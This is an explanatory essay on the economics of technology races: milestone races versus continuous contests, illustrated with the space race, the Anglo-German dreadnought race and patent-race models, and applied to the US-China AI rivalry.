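# Milestone races and continuous contests in technology, and whether secrecy or isolation gives a lasting lead in AI

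## What is the difference between a race to a milestone and a contest without an end?

Competition to develop a technology takes two basic forms. In a race to a milestone, rivals pursue one goal, such as a patentable drug, an atomic bomb or a Moon landing, and the contest ends when one of them reaches it. In a contest without an end, rivals such as navies or chip makers keep improving their technology for as long as they compete, and how much each benefits in a given year depends on how it compares with the others that year.

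A milestone race ends when one competitor first reaches a goal, and that competitor gets most or all of the reward. A continuous contest has no end point, and each competitor's reward at any time depends on its position relative to its rivals. People call both a "race", and politicians, executives and journalists now routinely use the word for the rivalry in artificial intelligence (AI) between companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or between the United States and China. They often don't make clear which kind of contest they mean. The kind of contest affects how much effort is worthwhile and how valuable a head start is.

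Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, make the same distinction but call the two kinds of race "definite" and "indefinite". A definite race has a clear finish line, and winning it has irreversible effects. The competitors' positions before the end don't matter, so the hare gains nothing by leading the tortoise for most of the course. An indefinite race has no clear finish line, relative positions matter throughout, and later events can reverse wins and losses. They illustrate this with the old joke about two hikers and a bear, in which one hiker stops to put on running shoes because he only has to outrun his friend, not the bear.

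### The Moon and the dreadnoughts

The contest to land a person on the Moon was close to a pure milestone race. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in October 1957 and the first person in April 1961. The next month President Kennedy asked the United States to land a man on the Moon and bring him home before the decade was out, and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. The early Soviet firsts had won a good deal of prestige, so there was some reward along the way. But they did not count towards Kennedy's goal, and no later Soviet landing could have changed who got there first.

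The winner of a milestone race may keep little beyond the permanent record of having come first. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) calls the space race inconclusive because both countries retreated from further human exploration for decades once the Moon leg was over. Prasad and Welch's example of a definite race is a lunar colony rather than a landing. Colonists would hold ground that their rivals want and could take only at great expense, whereas a landing leaves the Moon open to the next visitor.

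Prasad and Welch's example of an indefinite race is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany's Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900 set out plans for a fleet that would reach two-thirds of British strength in capital ships, the largest warships of the day. The historian Dirk Bönker explains in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) that the German naval chief, Admiral Tirpitz, wanted the fleet to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power. The fleet's value to Germany in any year therefore depended on how many ships the British had.

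In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns that made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Britain had reached this milestone first, but the contest continued. Germany included the new type in its Navy Bill that year, planning three large ships a year, and raised the rate to four in 1908. After the "Navy Scare" of 1909, Britain responded with a massive building programme and new taxes to pay for it. By 1914 newer "super-dreadnoughts" had made the original ship outdated.

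Published ship counts need to be compared with care. Prasad and Welch write that by 1908 Germany had four dreadnoughts to Britain's two, which would put Germany ahead. In the History Learning Site's yearly table, those are the numbers for 1908 alone. The table's totals from 1906 through 1908 are six dreadnought battleships and three battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armour) for Britain, against four battleships and no battlecruisers for Germany. Totals for 1914 differ because History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* counts only completed dreadnoughts, while Bönker includes ships still under construction.

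| Date | What the count covers | Britain | Germany | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | Battleships and battlecruisers, yearly figures added up | 9 | 4 | History Learning Site |
| 1914 | Completed dreadnoughts at the outbreak of war | 20 | 13 | History of War |
| 1914 | Battleships and battlecruisers, yearly figures added up | 38 | 24 | History Learning Site |
| 1914 | Battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction | 45 | 26 | 1914-1918-online |

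Britain leads in every row, but it is less clear how close Germany came to Tirpitz's two-thirds. Germany had 65 percent as many completed dreadnoughts as Britain, which is almost two-thirds, but only 58 percent as many when counting both completed ships and those under construction. This uncertainty is common in continuous contests. Without a finish line, competitors have to choose a measure to judge who is ahead, and reasonable measures give different results.

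Bönker judges that the race "was decided almost as soon as it started", because Britain could raise the money to stay ahead and Germany could not. This fits poorly with the third mark of an indefinite race. Prasad and Welch are right that no single year's building gave either side an irreversible edge and that Germany could always order more ships, but Britain led throughout.

### A prize or a flow of payoffs

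In a milestone race, the first competitor to finish receives a single prize, V. A lead before the finish is valuable only because it raises the chance of winning V. In a continuous contest, each competitor receives a flow payoff, which is a reward per unit of time that depends on who is ahead and by how much.

Suppose firm A leads firm B for nine years, and B then overtakes A and leads for the tenth. If the contest is a race to a milestone with a prize of 100, and B reaches it first on the last day, B gets 100 and A gets nothing. If instead the leader earns 10 a year, A ends up with 90 and B with 10, even though both firms have done the same things as in the race.

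Real contests mix the two. A company may collect a flow payoff by selling today's product against its rivals' while it chases the prize of a breakthrough that would change the whole market. Beall (2025), testifying to a US House committee, split the AI rivalry with China along roughly these lines. Beall argued that one race is for commercial dominance and the economic and military edge that comes with it, and the other is towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Beall thought America could win the commercial race, and that the superintelligence race "cannot be won — only survived", which would mean it has a finish line but no prize for anyone.

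Many prizes are also flow payoffs. A patent, for instance, pays out through years of protected sales. The size of such a prize depends on how long the winner keeps its position, which the models describe with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The event can be a discovery, a disaster or, as here, the loss of a lead. If a leader faces a constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year, its lead will last two years on average and have about a 61 percent chance of surviving the first year.

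Now let a leader earn π a year for as long as it stays in front, let h be the hazard rate of losing the lead, and let r be the discount rate, the rate at which later money counts for less. A payment due at time t is worth only e^(−rt) of its face value today, and the leader will still be in front to collect it with probability e^(−ht). Adding up all future payments gives the value of holding the lead:

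π / (r + h)

If π is 10 and r is 5 percent a year, a lead that nobody can take away is worth 200. It is worth about 67 at a hazard rate of 0.1, and about 18 at 0.5. The formula leaves out the cost of staying ahead and the chance of regaining a lost lead. So when the lead in a continuous contest almost never changes hands, taking it can be much like winning a race for a prize, even though the rivals keep competing.

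### Leads, and how rivals close them

Writers on AI measure leads in two ways. A capability lead is how much better the leader's technology is than the follower's at one moment. A time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If the leader scores 60 on a test and the follower scores 50, the capability lead is 10 points. The time lead is six months if the follower gains 20 points a year, but three months if it gains 40. A lead can therefore shrink in time while it holds steady or even grows in capability. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, put American AI models "six months ahead" of Chinese ones in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank. That is a time lead, which does not measure how much better the American models were.

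Followers catch up partly because of spillover, which is knowledge that one competitor produces and others can use. Britain took the risk of finding out whether an all-big-gun battleship was a good idea. Once the ship was afloat, German planners knew that it was and could build their own.

A decisive strategic advantage, at the far end of the scale, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chose to. EA Forum's *AI race*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes technology races as winner-take-all and raises the possibility that the winner of an AI race would gain such an advantage. An ordinary lead, even a long one, falls well short of that. Britain kept its naval superiority up to 1914 but still could not dictate to Germany, which had the strongest army on the continent. Bönker thinks losing the naval race contributed to a panic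 among German leaders about their country's standing, and that without this panic they would not have taken the risks they took in July 1914.

### "Winning the Race"

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) uses the language of a milestone race but mostly describes a continuous contest. "Winning the Race" appears above its title, and the three officials who signed the introduction wrote that America must win "just like we won the space race". If the race has a finish and the winner keeps the prize, nearly any sacrifice to get there first is worthwhile, and the officials list regulation among the obstacles to remove. But they name no event in the introduction that would count as finishing. They expect the benefits to go to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", which is a test of relative position. In the preamble, President Trump calls on the country to "achieve and maintain"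 technological dominance, whereas a milestone such as a Moon landing doesn't have to be maintained once it is reached.

Huang has described AI as a "long-term, infinite race", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), though in the same article he predicts that China will win it and hopes for an American share of 80 percent of the world market. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, rejects the comparison with the bomb and the Moon landing because AI is not "a discrete project with a clear endpoint". It then advises America to run like a marathoner, although a marathon is Prasad and Welch's first example of a race with a finish. Critics writing in Lawfare also object to the race metaphor because AI has no clear endpoint. On this view, a country has to keep up for decades, and having schools, factories and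 armies that know how to use AI may matter more than having the best model in a given month. In November 2026, with Trump and President Xi Jinping about to discuss AI at a summit in Shenzhen, Liu and Widder (2026) were still asking how real the race was in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*.

### No finish line, no lasting winner

The claim that AI has no finish line can be true without the claim that nobody can win for good, and vice versa. The dreadnought race had no finish line, but the same country led it from start to end. The winner's gains from the Moon race faded, even though that race had a finish line.

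Writers on AI disagree about whether the race has an end and whether a lead would last. Prasad and Welch hold that the race is indefinite, yet they fear permanent losses from it. They argue that if China were first to develop AI that transforms an economy, the gap in national income could widen exponentially. Even a brief period of Chinese parity, they add, might tempt Xi to move against Taiwan before the chance passed. They conclude that America must stay ahead at every moment. The July article in Axios also sees no clear finish line, but it concludes that innovations in AI spread so quickly that the American edge is "largely meaningless". In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern grants that there is a finish line but doubts that reaching it first would secure a lasting win. Gwern asks what good it would do America to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI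 that matches people across the board, a year or two before China if America then stood by while China caught up.

The two claims also need different evidence. Whether AI has a finish line depends on what the rewards are tied to, especially whether reaching some level of capability would settle the contest. Whether anyone can win for good depends on h in the formula above, that is, on how fast followers close the gap and whether a leader can use its lead time to slow them down.

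## How do rivals behave when the first to finish takes the prize?

Economists worked out much of the theory of milestone races between the late 1970s and the late 1980s, with patents in mind. In their models, two firms look for the same invention, and the first to find it gets a patent, the prize V. The models differ mainly in how much a firm's past work counts. In the earliest models it counts for nothing, so neither firm can ever be ahead. In some later models, a one-day head start is enough to make the rival give up, unless the rival has some way to overtake the leader.

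### Races without memory

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had each firm choose a research budget at the start and pay all of it at once. A bigger budget buys a higher hazard rate of discovery. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply under the same title, had firms pay by the year until one of them succeeds, which is closer to how a laboratory pays its staff. If a firm spends x a year it discovers at hazard rate h(x), and if its rival spends y, the race is worth this much to the firm:

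(h(x)V − x) / (r + h(x) + h(y))

The numerator is the firm's chance of discovery per year times the prize, minus what it spends. The denominator is the discount rate r plus the chance per year that either firm ends the race. The formula has the same form as the value of a lead, π / (r + h), because in both cases a stream of money runs until something stops it.

Suppose V = 100, r = 0.1 and h(x) = 0.1√x, so that a firm has to quadruple its spending to double its hazard rate. Each rival picks the spending that is best for it given what the others spend. The table compares the outcome with what one firm would do alone, and with what two firms would do if they agreed to maximise their combined value.

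| Who is searching | Spending per firm per year | Average time to discovery | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 5.4 | 4.3 years | 53.7 |
| Two firms with a joint plan | 3.2 | 2.8 years | 32.1 |
| Two rivals | 12.9 | 1.4 years | 28.1 |
| Three rivals | 16.7 | 0.8 years | 18.2 |

Two rivals spend four times as much as they would under the joint plan, finish in half the time and end up poorer. The joint plan is hard to keep to because each firm can gain by breaking it. If one firm sticks to 3.2, the other can raise its own value from 32.1 to 36.3 by spending 10.1, which cuts the first firm's value to 24.6. Spending more brings a firm's own win closer and makes its rival's less likely, and the firm has no reason to care about the second effect. The first firm then has a reason to spend more too, and both raise their spending until each spends 12.9, where neither can gain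 by changing. The joint plan is best for the two firms, but not necessarily for others, such as patients waiting for a drug, who might well prefer the race.

Loury found that each firm spends less when more firms join, because its chance of winning is smaller, while Lee and Wilde found that each spends more. In the example, a third rival raises each firm's spending from 12.9 to 16.7 a year, but if the firms have to pay up front, it lowers each firm's payment from 12.3 to 10.5. Vickers (1985), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Patent Races and Market Structure*, calls the contrast somewhat misleading, since one figure is a yearly rate and the other is a total. With a third rival the race ends sooner, so each firm pays the higher yearly rate for less time, and its expected total spending falls from about 18 to about 14.

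In these models a firm that has searched for five years without luck is no closer to the discovery than one that starts today on the same budget. Economists call such a race memoryless. Since no firm can fall behind, none has a reason to give up. Vickers argues that this isn't properly a race, because in a race past efforts matter.

### How a tiny head start can end the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models races in which experience improves a firm's chance of success. In its first model, a firm either stays in the race at a fixed cost per year or leaves for good. The longer it has spent on research, the higher its hazard rate, which is its chance of finishing at a given moment if it hasn't already. One firm starts slightly before the other, and the race is profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay to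 the end.

Suppose each firm's hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.1 with each year of experience. Research costs each firm 20 a year, the prize is 100, and there is no discounting. A firm working alone takes 4.0 years on average to finish, so it pays about 79 to win 100. If two firms start together and never quit, the first finishes in 2.8 years on average. Each pays about 56 for an even chance at 100, so it expects to lose about 6.

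Now give one firm a head start of a month. If both stayed to the end, the follower would still win about 49 percent of the time. In the model it drops out at once anyway, for the following reasons:

1. A firm's prospects improve as it gains experience, because the early months, when discovery is unlikely, are behind it. After about 3.7 months of research, the leader would break even against a rival that never quit. From then on it has no reason to leave.
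2. The follower has only 2.7 months of experience at that moment. It faces a rival that is sure to stay, and it would expect to lose about 2 by carrying on. So it drops out.
3. Just before that moment, the leader can see that the follower is about to leave it alone with a profitable project, so it stays. The follower can see this too, and has no reason to keep paying.
4. The same reasoning applies to the moment before, and the one before that, back to the day the follower would have started. It never starts.

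A head start of an hour would work as well as one of a month, as long as the leader is certain to stay ahead, because it would then always reach the break-even point first. Preemption means that a leader's head start makes rivals give up before the race is over. Fudenberg and colleagues call this case ε-preemption, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity.

The result depends on the prize being too small for both firms to expect a profit if neither quits. If the prize in the example were 120 instead of 100, both would expect a profit, and the month's head start would drive neither out. A very large prize, relative to the cost of pursuing it, therefore keeps followers in the race. The result also depends on firms being unable to commit in advance to staying in. If the late starter could commit to staying whatever happened, the early starter would leave instead.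 Fudenberg and colleagues rule this out by allowing only threats that a firm would want to carry out when the time came.

### Getting past the leader

Leapfrogging, in which a follower overtakes the leader without first catching up step by step, restores competition. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways it can happen.

In a project with several stages, luck in the first stage can make a rival quit. Suppose firms need a preliminary discovery before they can work on the patentable design. Each stage costs a firm 20 a year and has a hazard rate of 0.5, the prize is 100, and the discount rate is 0.1. Being the only firm in the second stage is worth (0.5 × 100 − 20) / (0.1 + 0.5) = 50, while sharing that stage with a rival is worth only 27. Once one firm reaches the second stage, the other can gain at most 27 by catching up. At a hazard rate of 0.5, that is an expected gain of about 14 a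 year, which is less than the 20 it costs to continue, so the firm quits.

While both firms are in the first stage, however, each is pursuing a position worth 50, which justifies spending 20 a year even with a rival in the race. Both compete until one makes the preliminary discovery. Preemption still happens, but only after that discovery, and the firm that makes it may be the one that started later. When experience also matters in the first stage, the follower may stay out from the start, compete for a limited time or keep competing, depending on the costs and odds.

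The other way for a follower to overtake the leader is to speed up before the leader can see it. In this version of the race, a firm needs a known number of steps to finish. In each period it can take one step, two steps at more than twice the cost, or none. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and if they are tied they split the prize.

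Suppose the leader has one step left and the follower has two. The prize is 100, going slowly costs 8, and going fast costs 20. The follower would go fast and force a tie if it knew the leader would go slowly, and would quit if it knew the leader would go fast. But if the follower were sure to quit, the leader would be paying for speed it didn't need. So both choose at random. The leader goes slowly 40 percent of the time and fast the rest, while the follower goes fast 24 percent of the time and otherwise quits. A follower two or more steps behind can't catch up in a single unseen move, so it drops out.

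The more often firms can observe each other, the smaller the lead needed to drive out a rival. If the leader sees everything immediately, any lead is enough. Secrecy therefore helps the follower in this model, because it gives the follower time to close the gap before the leader responds. A leader is better off if its rival knows exactly how far behind it is. The model leaves out the separate use of secrecy to prevent copying.

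### Does the follower ease off or try harder?

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which progress is uncertain and rivals adjust their effort as the race unfolds. In its main, one-dimensional model, the leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. In a second, two-dimensional model, the same results hold only under certain conditions.

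Vickers's thesis illustrates the pattern with a numerical example of a small race. A firm has up to three stages to complete. Its hazard rate at each stage equals its effort, and its yearly cost is half the square of that effort. The table gives effort as a fraction of the prize.

| Stages left for leader and follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
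| 1 and 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| 2 and 2 (level) | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 |
| 3 and 3 (level) | 0.299 | 0.299 |

The second row shows why the leader works harder. If the leader completes the next stage first, it wins V. If the follower does, the two are level with one stage to go, and the position is worth a third of V to each. The difference between these outcomes is therefore two-thirds of V for the leader but only a third for the follower, which either draws level or loses. The leader completes the next stage first about 60 percent of the time and wins the race about 80 percent of the time.

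Both firms ease off as the gap between them grows. A leader with one stage left works less than half as hard when its rival has three stages left as when its rival has two. But the follower eases off even more, so a lead tends to grow.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, objected that real laggards often fight back, citing the race to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project was aiming to finish in 2005 when a private company, Celera Genomics, set out in 1998 to finish first. The public project moved its target up to 2003 and sped up sharply. Celera, which had started well behind, completed a draft in 2000. Doraszelski counts this as a win for Celera, although the two sides announced their drafts together that June. Even if the race was a tie, Celera kept competing when the earlier models would have predicted that it would give up.

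In Doraszelski's model, a firm's hazard rate is the sum of a part from its current research and a part from the knowledge it has built up, some of which it may forget over time. A leader with a large stock of knowledge has a good chance of success even if it spends less on research, so it cuts back. A follower has little knowledge and has to rely on current effort. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. It leads a firm to spend less as its knowledge grows, whereas a firm in the stage-by-stage models works harder as it gets closer to the end.

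The equations have no exact solution, so Doraszelski solved them numerically for 1,458 combinations of assumptions, discarding a few percent because of numerical problems. When the chance of discovery rose in proportion to knowledge, the follower always outspent the leader and the gap narrowed. When each addition to knowledge was worth more than the last, the follower outspent the leader at every point in only 13 percent of cases, though the gap still narrowed throughout in 68 percent. A follower could narrow the gap and still be likely to lose. In one example, the follower started with no knowledge against a leader with one and a half times the long-run level, outspent the leader throughout, and won only 28 percent of the time.

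Doraszelski did not fit the model to the genome race, and it matches the race only partly. Celera's persistence fits well. The pure knowledge effect would have led the public project to relax, but the project sped up. The model allows for this too, since a firm that already knows a lot can respond aggressively when a rival gains on it. Celera also used data that the public project released along the way, and the model leaves out spillovers of this kind.

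Doraszelski also cites studies of high-end computers and disk drives in which firms behind the frontier tried harder to catch up. Firms in these industries release one product after another, so the studies may be better evidence about continuous contests than about races for a single prize. Doraszelski concedes that the result depends on adding the two parts of the hazard rate. If old knowledge were useful only in combination with current research, the leader would have more reason to keep working, and leads would be more likely to grow.

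A follower can also switch to a riskier approach instead of changing how hard it works. *Hail Mary Pass* (Chang Liu, 2023) models a race in which each competitor chooses between steady progress and a gamble. A follower that isn't too far behind gambles even when the gamble yields less progress on average, because steady progress would certainly leave it behind. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the follower drops out. Without the option to gamble, the smallest head start decides the race again.

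### A race in the laboratory

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play a version of the step-by-step race for money. They played 470 races in pairs, over eight sessions at a Montreal laboratory. In each round a player invested 0, 1 or 2 points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units of laboratory money. The first to reach 16 points won 20 units, worth 5 Canadian dollars, and players who tied on points at the finish split the prize. If both invested in a round, each got an extra point, to represent what firms learn from each other's research. Players could see each other's past choices. Some pairs started level, and others started two or four points apart. Long races began at or near zero points, and short ones began at eight or more.

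According to the theory, tied players should both invest 2 points every round. A player who is two or more points behind should quit immediately, leaving the leader to finish while investing less per round.

Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. In long races, players invested an average of 1.65 points when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. The order was the same in short races, and it matches what the theory predicts.

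But followers were slow to quit. When they were two points behind, they invested nothing only 21 percent of the time and invested the maximum 61 percent of the time. Leaders two points ahead also kept investing heavily, choosing the maximum 73 percent of the time when the theory predicted they would coast. Most players eventually gave up, and those five or more points behind followed the theory about 94 percent of the time. Overall, 62.4 percent of decisions matched the theory, and the share rose in the second half of the sessions.

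This fighting reduced the pairs' combined earnings. In theory, pairs that started two points apart should have wasted nothing, because the follower should have quit. They lost 20 percent of the most they could have earned together in long races, and 10 percent in short ones. Pairs that started level lost 27 percent in long races and 14 percent in short ones, somewhat less than the 38 and 17 percent the theory predicts. A head start usually decided the winner, but it reduced wasteful spending much less than predicted.

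It is hard to say how far this carries over to companies. The stakes were small, and someone who has come to a laboratory for two hours may prefer to keep competing in a lost race rather than sit idle. Other experiments have also given the theory less support. Kassab and Xie report that when Zizzo (2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model, leaders did not invest more than followers.

### What the models take for granted

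All of these models assume that everyone knows the goal. Firms in a memoryless race can't tell how long the search will take, but they know what they are looking for and would recognise it. The preemption argument also requires that the follower knows it is behind, and that both firms can reason backwards from a point where continuing is worthwhile for only one of them. In the laboratory, the finish was at 16 points and both players could see the score. Firms that disagree about what counts as finishing, or about which of them is closer, can't reason backwards from the same point, and a follower that wrongly believes it is ahead won't drop out.

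The models also assume that a firm earns far more by finishing just before its rival than just after. Fudenberg and colleagues accept that a patent may not prevent imitation, but their model still requires this gap. Doraszelski examined what happens as the gap shrinks. If the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, and so earns as much as the winner, each firm's research helps its rival as much as itself. The race then becomes a waiting game, in which both firms do too little research because each would rather let the other pay for it.

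Vickers borrows a distinction from the economist Partha Dasgupta between tournaments, such as patent races, and competition in which each firm gradually lowers its own costs through research. Firms in the second kind earn more as they improve, but there is no point at which one of them wins.

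## How do rivals behave when the reward goes to whoever is ahead at the moment?

The formula π / (r + h) gives the value of a lead in both kinds of contest, because a prize can be treated as a lead that is never lost (h = 0). With the same income (π) of 10 a year and discount rate (r) of 5 percent as before, a lead that lasts half a year on average (h = 2) is worth about 4.9, compared with 200 for a permanent one.

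A small time lead doesn't necessarily mean a high h. A leader can stay six months ahead for twenty years if it advances as fast as its follower.

In a continuous contest, a firm that loses the lead can regain it. Suppose two firms swap places at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, only the leader earns a profit, of 10 a year, and future profits are discounted at 5% a year. The leader's expected profits are then worth about 105 today and the follower's about 95, so being ahead is worth only about 10 more than being behind. In general the difference is π / (r + 2h), where π is the leader's annual profit, r is the discount rate and h is the hazard rate. This difference is a firm's incentive to spend money on taking or keeping the lead.

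These calculations take h as given. In economists' models of endless competition, h depends on how hard each rival works, because the leader can spend money to protect its lead and the follower can spend to end it. The lead tends to change hands if followers try harder, but one firm can stay in front for a very long time if leaders do.

### Ahead, level or behind

*A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen, 1989) calls the question of who tries harder the "Avis Question", after the car-rental company that advertised that it was number two and tried harder. In its model, a firm can be ahead of its rival, level with it or behind it. Spending on research improves a firm's chance of moving up, or of staying ahead if it already leads.

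The following example meets Rasmusen's assumptions. Two firms compete for three years in a market worth 100 a year. A firm that is ahead takes all 100, and level firms take 50 each. In each of the first two years, both firms decide how much to spend on research, and then one makes an advance. If the firms were level, the one that makes the advance goes ahead. If one was already ahead, an advance by the follower brings them level, and an advance by the leader keeps it ahead. If one firm spends a and the other spends b, the first makes the advance with probability 0.5 + 0.08(√a − √b), so equal spending gives equal odds.

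| Research spending | Each firm, if level | Leader, if one is ahead | Follower, if one is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 36 | 12.1 | 6.4 |
| Year 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

Spending in year 2 affects only the income of year 3. A leader spends to keep its income from falling from 100 to 50, and a follower spends to get 50 instead of nothing. Both have 50 at stake, so they spend the same. Level firms have 100 at stake, because one will end up with the whole market and the other with none, and they spend four times as much.

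In year 1 the firms also consider their research spending in year 2, when each will spend 16 if they are level but only 4 if one is ahead. A leader that keeps its lead gains 75 in expected income and saves 12 in research, so it has 87 at stake. A follower that draws level gains the same 75 but has to spend 12 more in year 2, so it has only 63 at stake. The leader therefore spends nearly twice as much as the follower in year 1 and keeps its lead about 58 percent of the time.

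In the milestone races of Harris and Vickers, the leader works harder because it is closer to the prize. A contest that rewards whoever is ahead at the moment has no finish line. The leader still works harder, because extending its lead lets it avoid an expensive period of close competition, which the follower would enter by catching up.

Rasmusen abandoned the draft and acknowledges in its appendix that the proof for longer contests has a flaw, so the result is established only for two rounds of research. In the example, it still holds with a third round. When a year is added at the start, a leader spends about 20 in that year and a follower about 7.5.

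The result also depends on a follower having to draw level before it can take the lead. Rasmusen shows that if a single success put the follower straight into the lead, the leader, the follower and level firms would all spend the same in any round. If research did not help a leader defend its position, a leader in this model would have no reason to do any.

In a contest with no last round, almost any pattern of effort can be stable if the rivals are patient enough, because each can threaten to punish the other with a long burst of very high spending. That could include a truce in which neither does much research. Most of the later models rule this out by assuming that a firm's effort depends only on the current gap, not on its rival's past behavior.

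Rasmusen applies the model to arms races, among other things. He expects the leading country to spend more than its rival, and both to spend most when they are close. Britain's response to the Navy Scare of 1909 fits this, since Britain was ahead and built much faster when its lead narrowed.

### What makes a gap grow

Economists use the term increasing dominance for contests in which the leader tends to pull further ahead. In the opposite case, which Vickers called action-reaction, the follower tries harder and the lead tends to alternate.

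Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that the gap between two firms tends to move in whichever direction gives them the larger combined payoff. This tendency comes from what each firm stands to gain or lose, not from cooperation.

| Yearly income | Leader | Follower | Each firm, if level | What the leader loses if caught | What the follower gains by catching up |
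|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level firms fight a price war | 100 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| The leader can't serve the whole market | 60 | 10 | 45 | 15 | 35 |

In the first case, the two firms together earn 100 when one is ahead but only 60 when they are level. The leader has more to lose than the follower has to gain, so it tries harder and the gap tends to persist. In the second case, they earn a total of 70 when one is ahead and 90 when they are level, so the follower has more reason to try hard.

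Combined payoffs also include the cost of effort. If both firms can reduce their effort once the gap is very wide, the money they save also pushes the gap wider. The saving from not being level has the same effect in Rasmusen's model. But numerical simulations by Budd and colleagues showed that the pattern of effort and the movement of the gap can reinforce each other. In some equilibria, the follower works harder than the leader even though everything else favours the leader. The profits in each position are therefore not always enough to predict whether a lead will last.

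Rasmusen's model has only one leading position, so it can't show what happens when a leader tries to extend its lead. Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, allows gaps of many sizes between the firms and finds that competition is not generally fiercest when they are closest. Firms invest in two situations. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to extend its lead and make it last. A firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to avoid falling too far behind to ever catch up.

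A firm with a moderate lead may do less than one that is barely ahead or one that is close to winning. Andrews (2016), in *Two Ways to the Top*, explains that such a firm has no urgent need to defend its position and is not yet near the point where one more advance would discourage its rival. An outsider who sees only that a leader has paused its spending therefore can't tell whether it feels safe for now or has already won.

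The gap between two firms can grow even if both always spend the same amount and their combined income never changes. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms that each choose between two research paths. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, so the gap between them stays the same. A firm with a commanding lead already earns as much as it can, so it wants to be on the same path as its follower to keep the gap unchanged. The follower wants to be on a different path because it can catch up only if it succeeds when the leader fails.

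If one path is slightly more promising, the leader takes it more often than the follower does. The follower accepts a worse chance of success to be different from the leader, and on average it falls further behind. Cabral compares this to a sailing race between two boats, in which the leading boat copies the other's moves. If one path is much better, however, both firms take it, and a leader with several rivals can't copy them all.

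### When followers can copy

These models mostly leave out spillover. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) includes it in a model of an economy where every industry has two firms. A follower must draw level with the leader before it can go ahead. It can catch up through its own research or by copying, which costs nothing. If the follower's research succeeds at rate n a year and its copying at rate c, the leader's hazard rate of being caught is h = n + c.

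Copying weakens the incentive to get ahead, just as a higher discount rate would. For a firm level with its rival, the effective discount rate becomes r + c, as in the formula for the value of a lead.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) simplifies the model so that a leader can never be more than one step ahead. If the leader advances again, its follower automatically gets the leader's previous technology. A leader therefore gains nothing from research and does none, so only firms level with their rivals advance the best technology.

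We can use their equations to work out how copying affects both leads and progress. Suppose a leader earns 50 a year, followers and level firms earn nothing, and a firm must spend 50n² a year to succeed at rate n, with no discounting.

| Copying rate c | Research rate of each level firm | Research rate of a follower | Average length of a lead | Share of time that one firm is ahead | Advances in the best technology per decade |
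|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 2.4 years | 83% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 1.5 years | 65% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.9 years | 44% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.5 years | 19% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.2 years | 4% | 1.9 |

As copying gets easier, leads get shorter and every firm does less research of its own. Followers almost stop, because they can wait for the leader's technology to reach them. Yet up to a point, the industry progresses faster, because copying brings the firms level more often, and level firms both try to move ahead. Without copying, the industry spends most of its time with a leader who has no reason to innovate and a follower who is slow to catch up. When copying is very easy, a lead ends too soon to be worth much. The last row is close to the waiting game that Doraszelski found when the loser of a patent race could copy the invention for free.

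The conclusions are similar in the earlier paper, which allows larger gaps. A little copying almost always speeds up growth, but growth falls towards zero as copying becomes very easy.

### Evidence from British industry

The 2005 paper tested a related prediction about competition between level firms. Fiercer competition lowers their profits, so they have more to gain by getting ahead. But it also gives a follower less reason to catch up, because price competition would keep its profits low once it drew level. Aghion and colleagues therefore expected innovation to rise and then fall as competition increased, in an upside-down U.

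They matched patents to the accounts of 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They gave more weight to patents that were often cited by later ones, and treated an industry as more competitive if its firms had thinner profit margins. Innovation did rise and then fall as competition increased, peaking near the median industry, where profits after the cost of capital were about 5 percent of sales. Since successful innovation can itself reduce competition, they also used changes in competition that came from privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority, and found the same rise and fall.

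Industries in which firms had similar productivity produced more patents than the sample as a whole, at every level of competition. In more competitive industries, the average firm was further behind the most productive one. This fits the model, in which fierce competition makes evenly matched firms try hard to get ahead but gives firms that are behind little reason to catch up.

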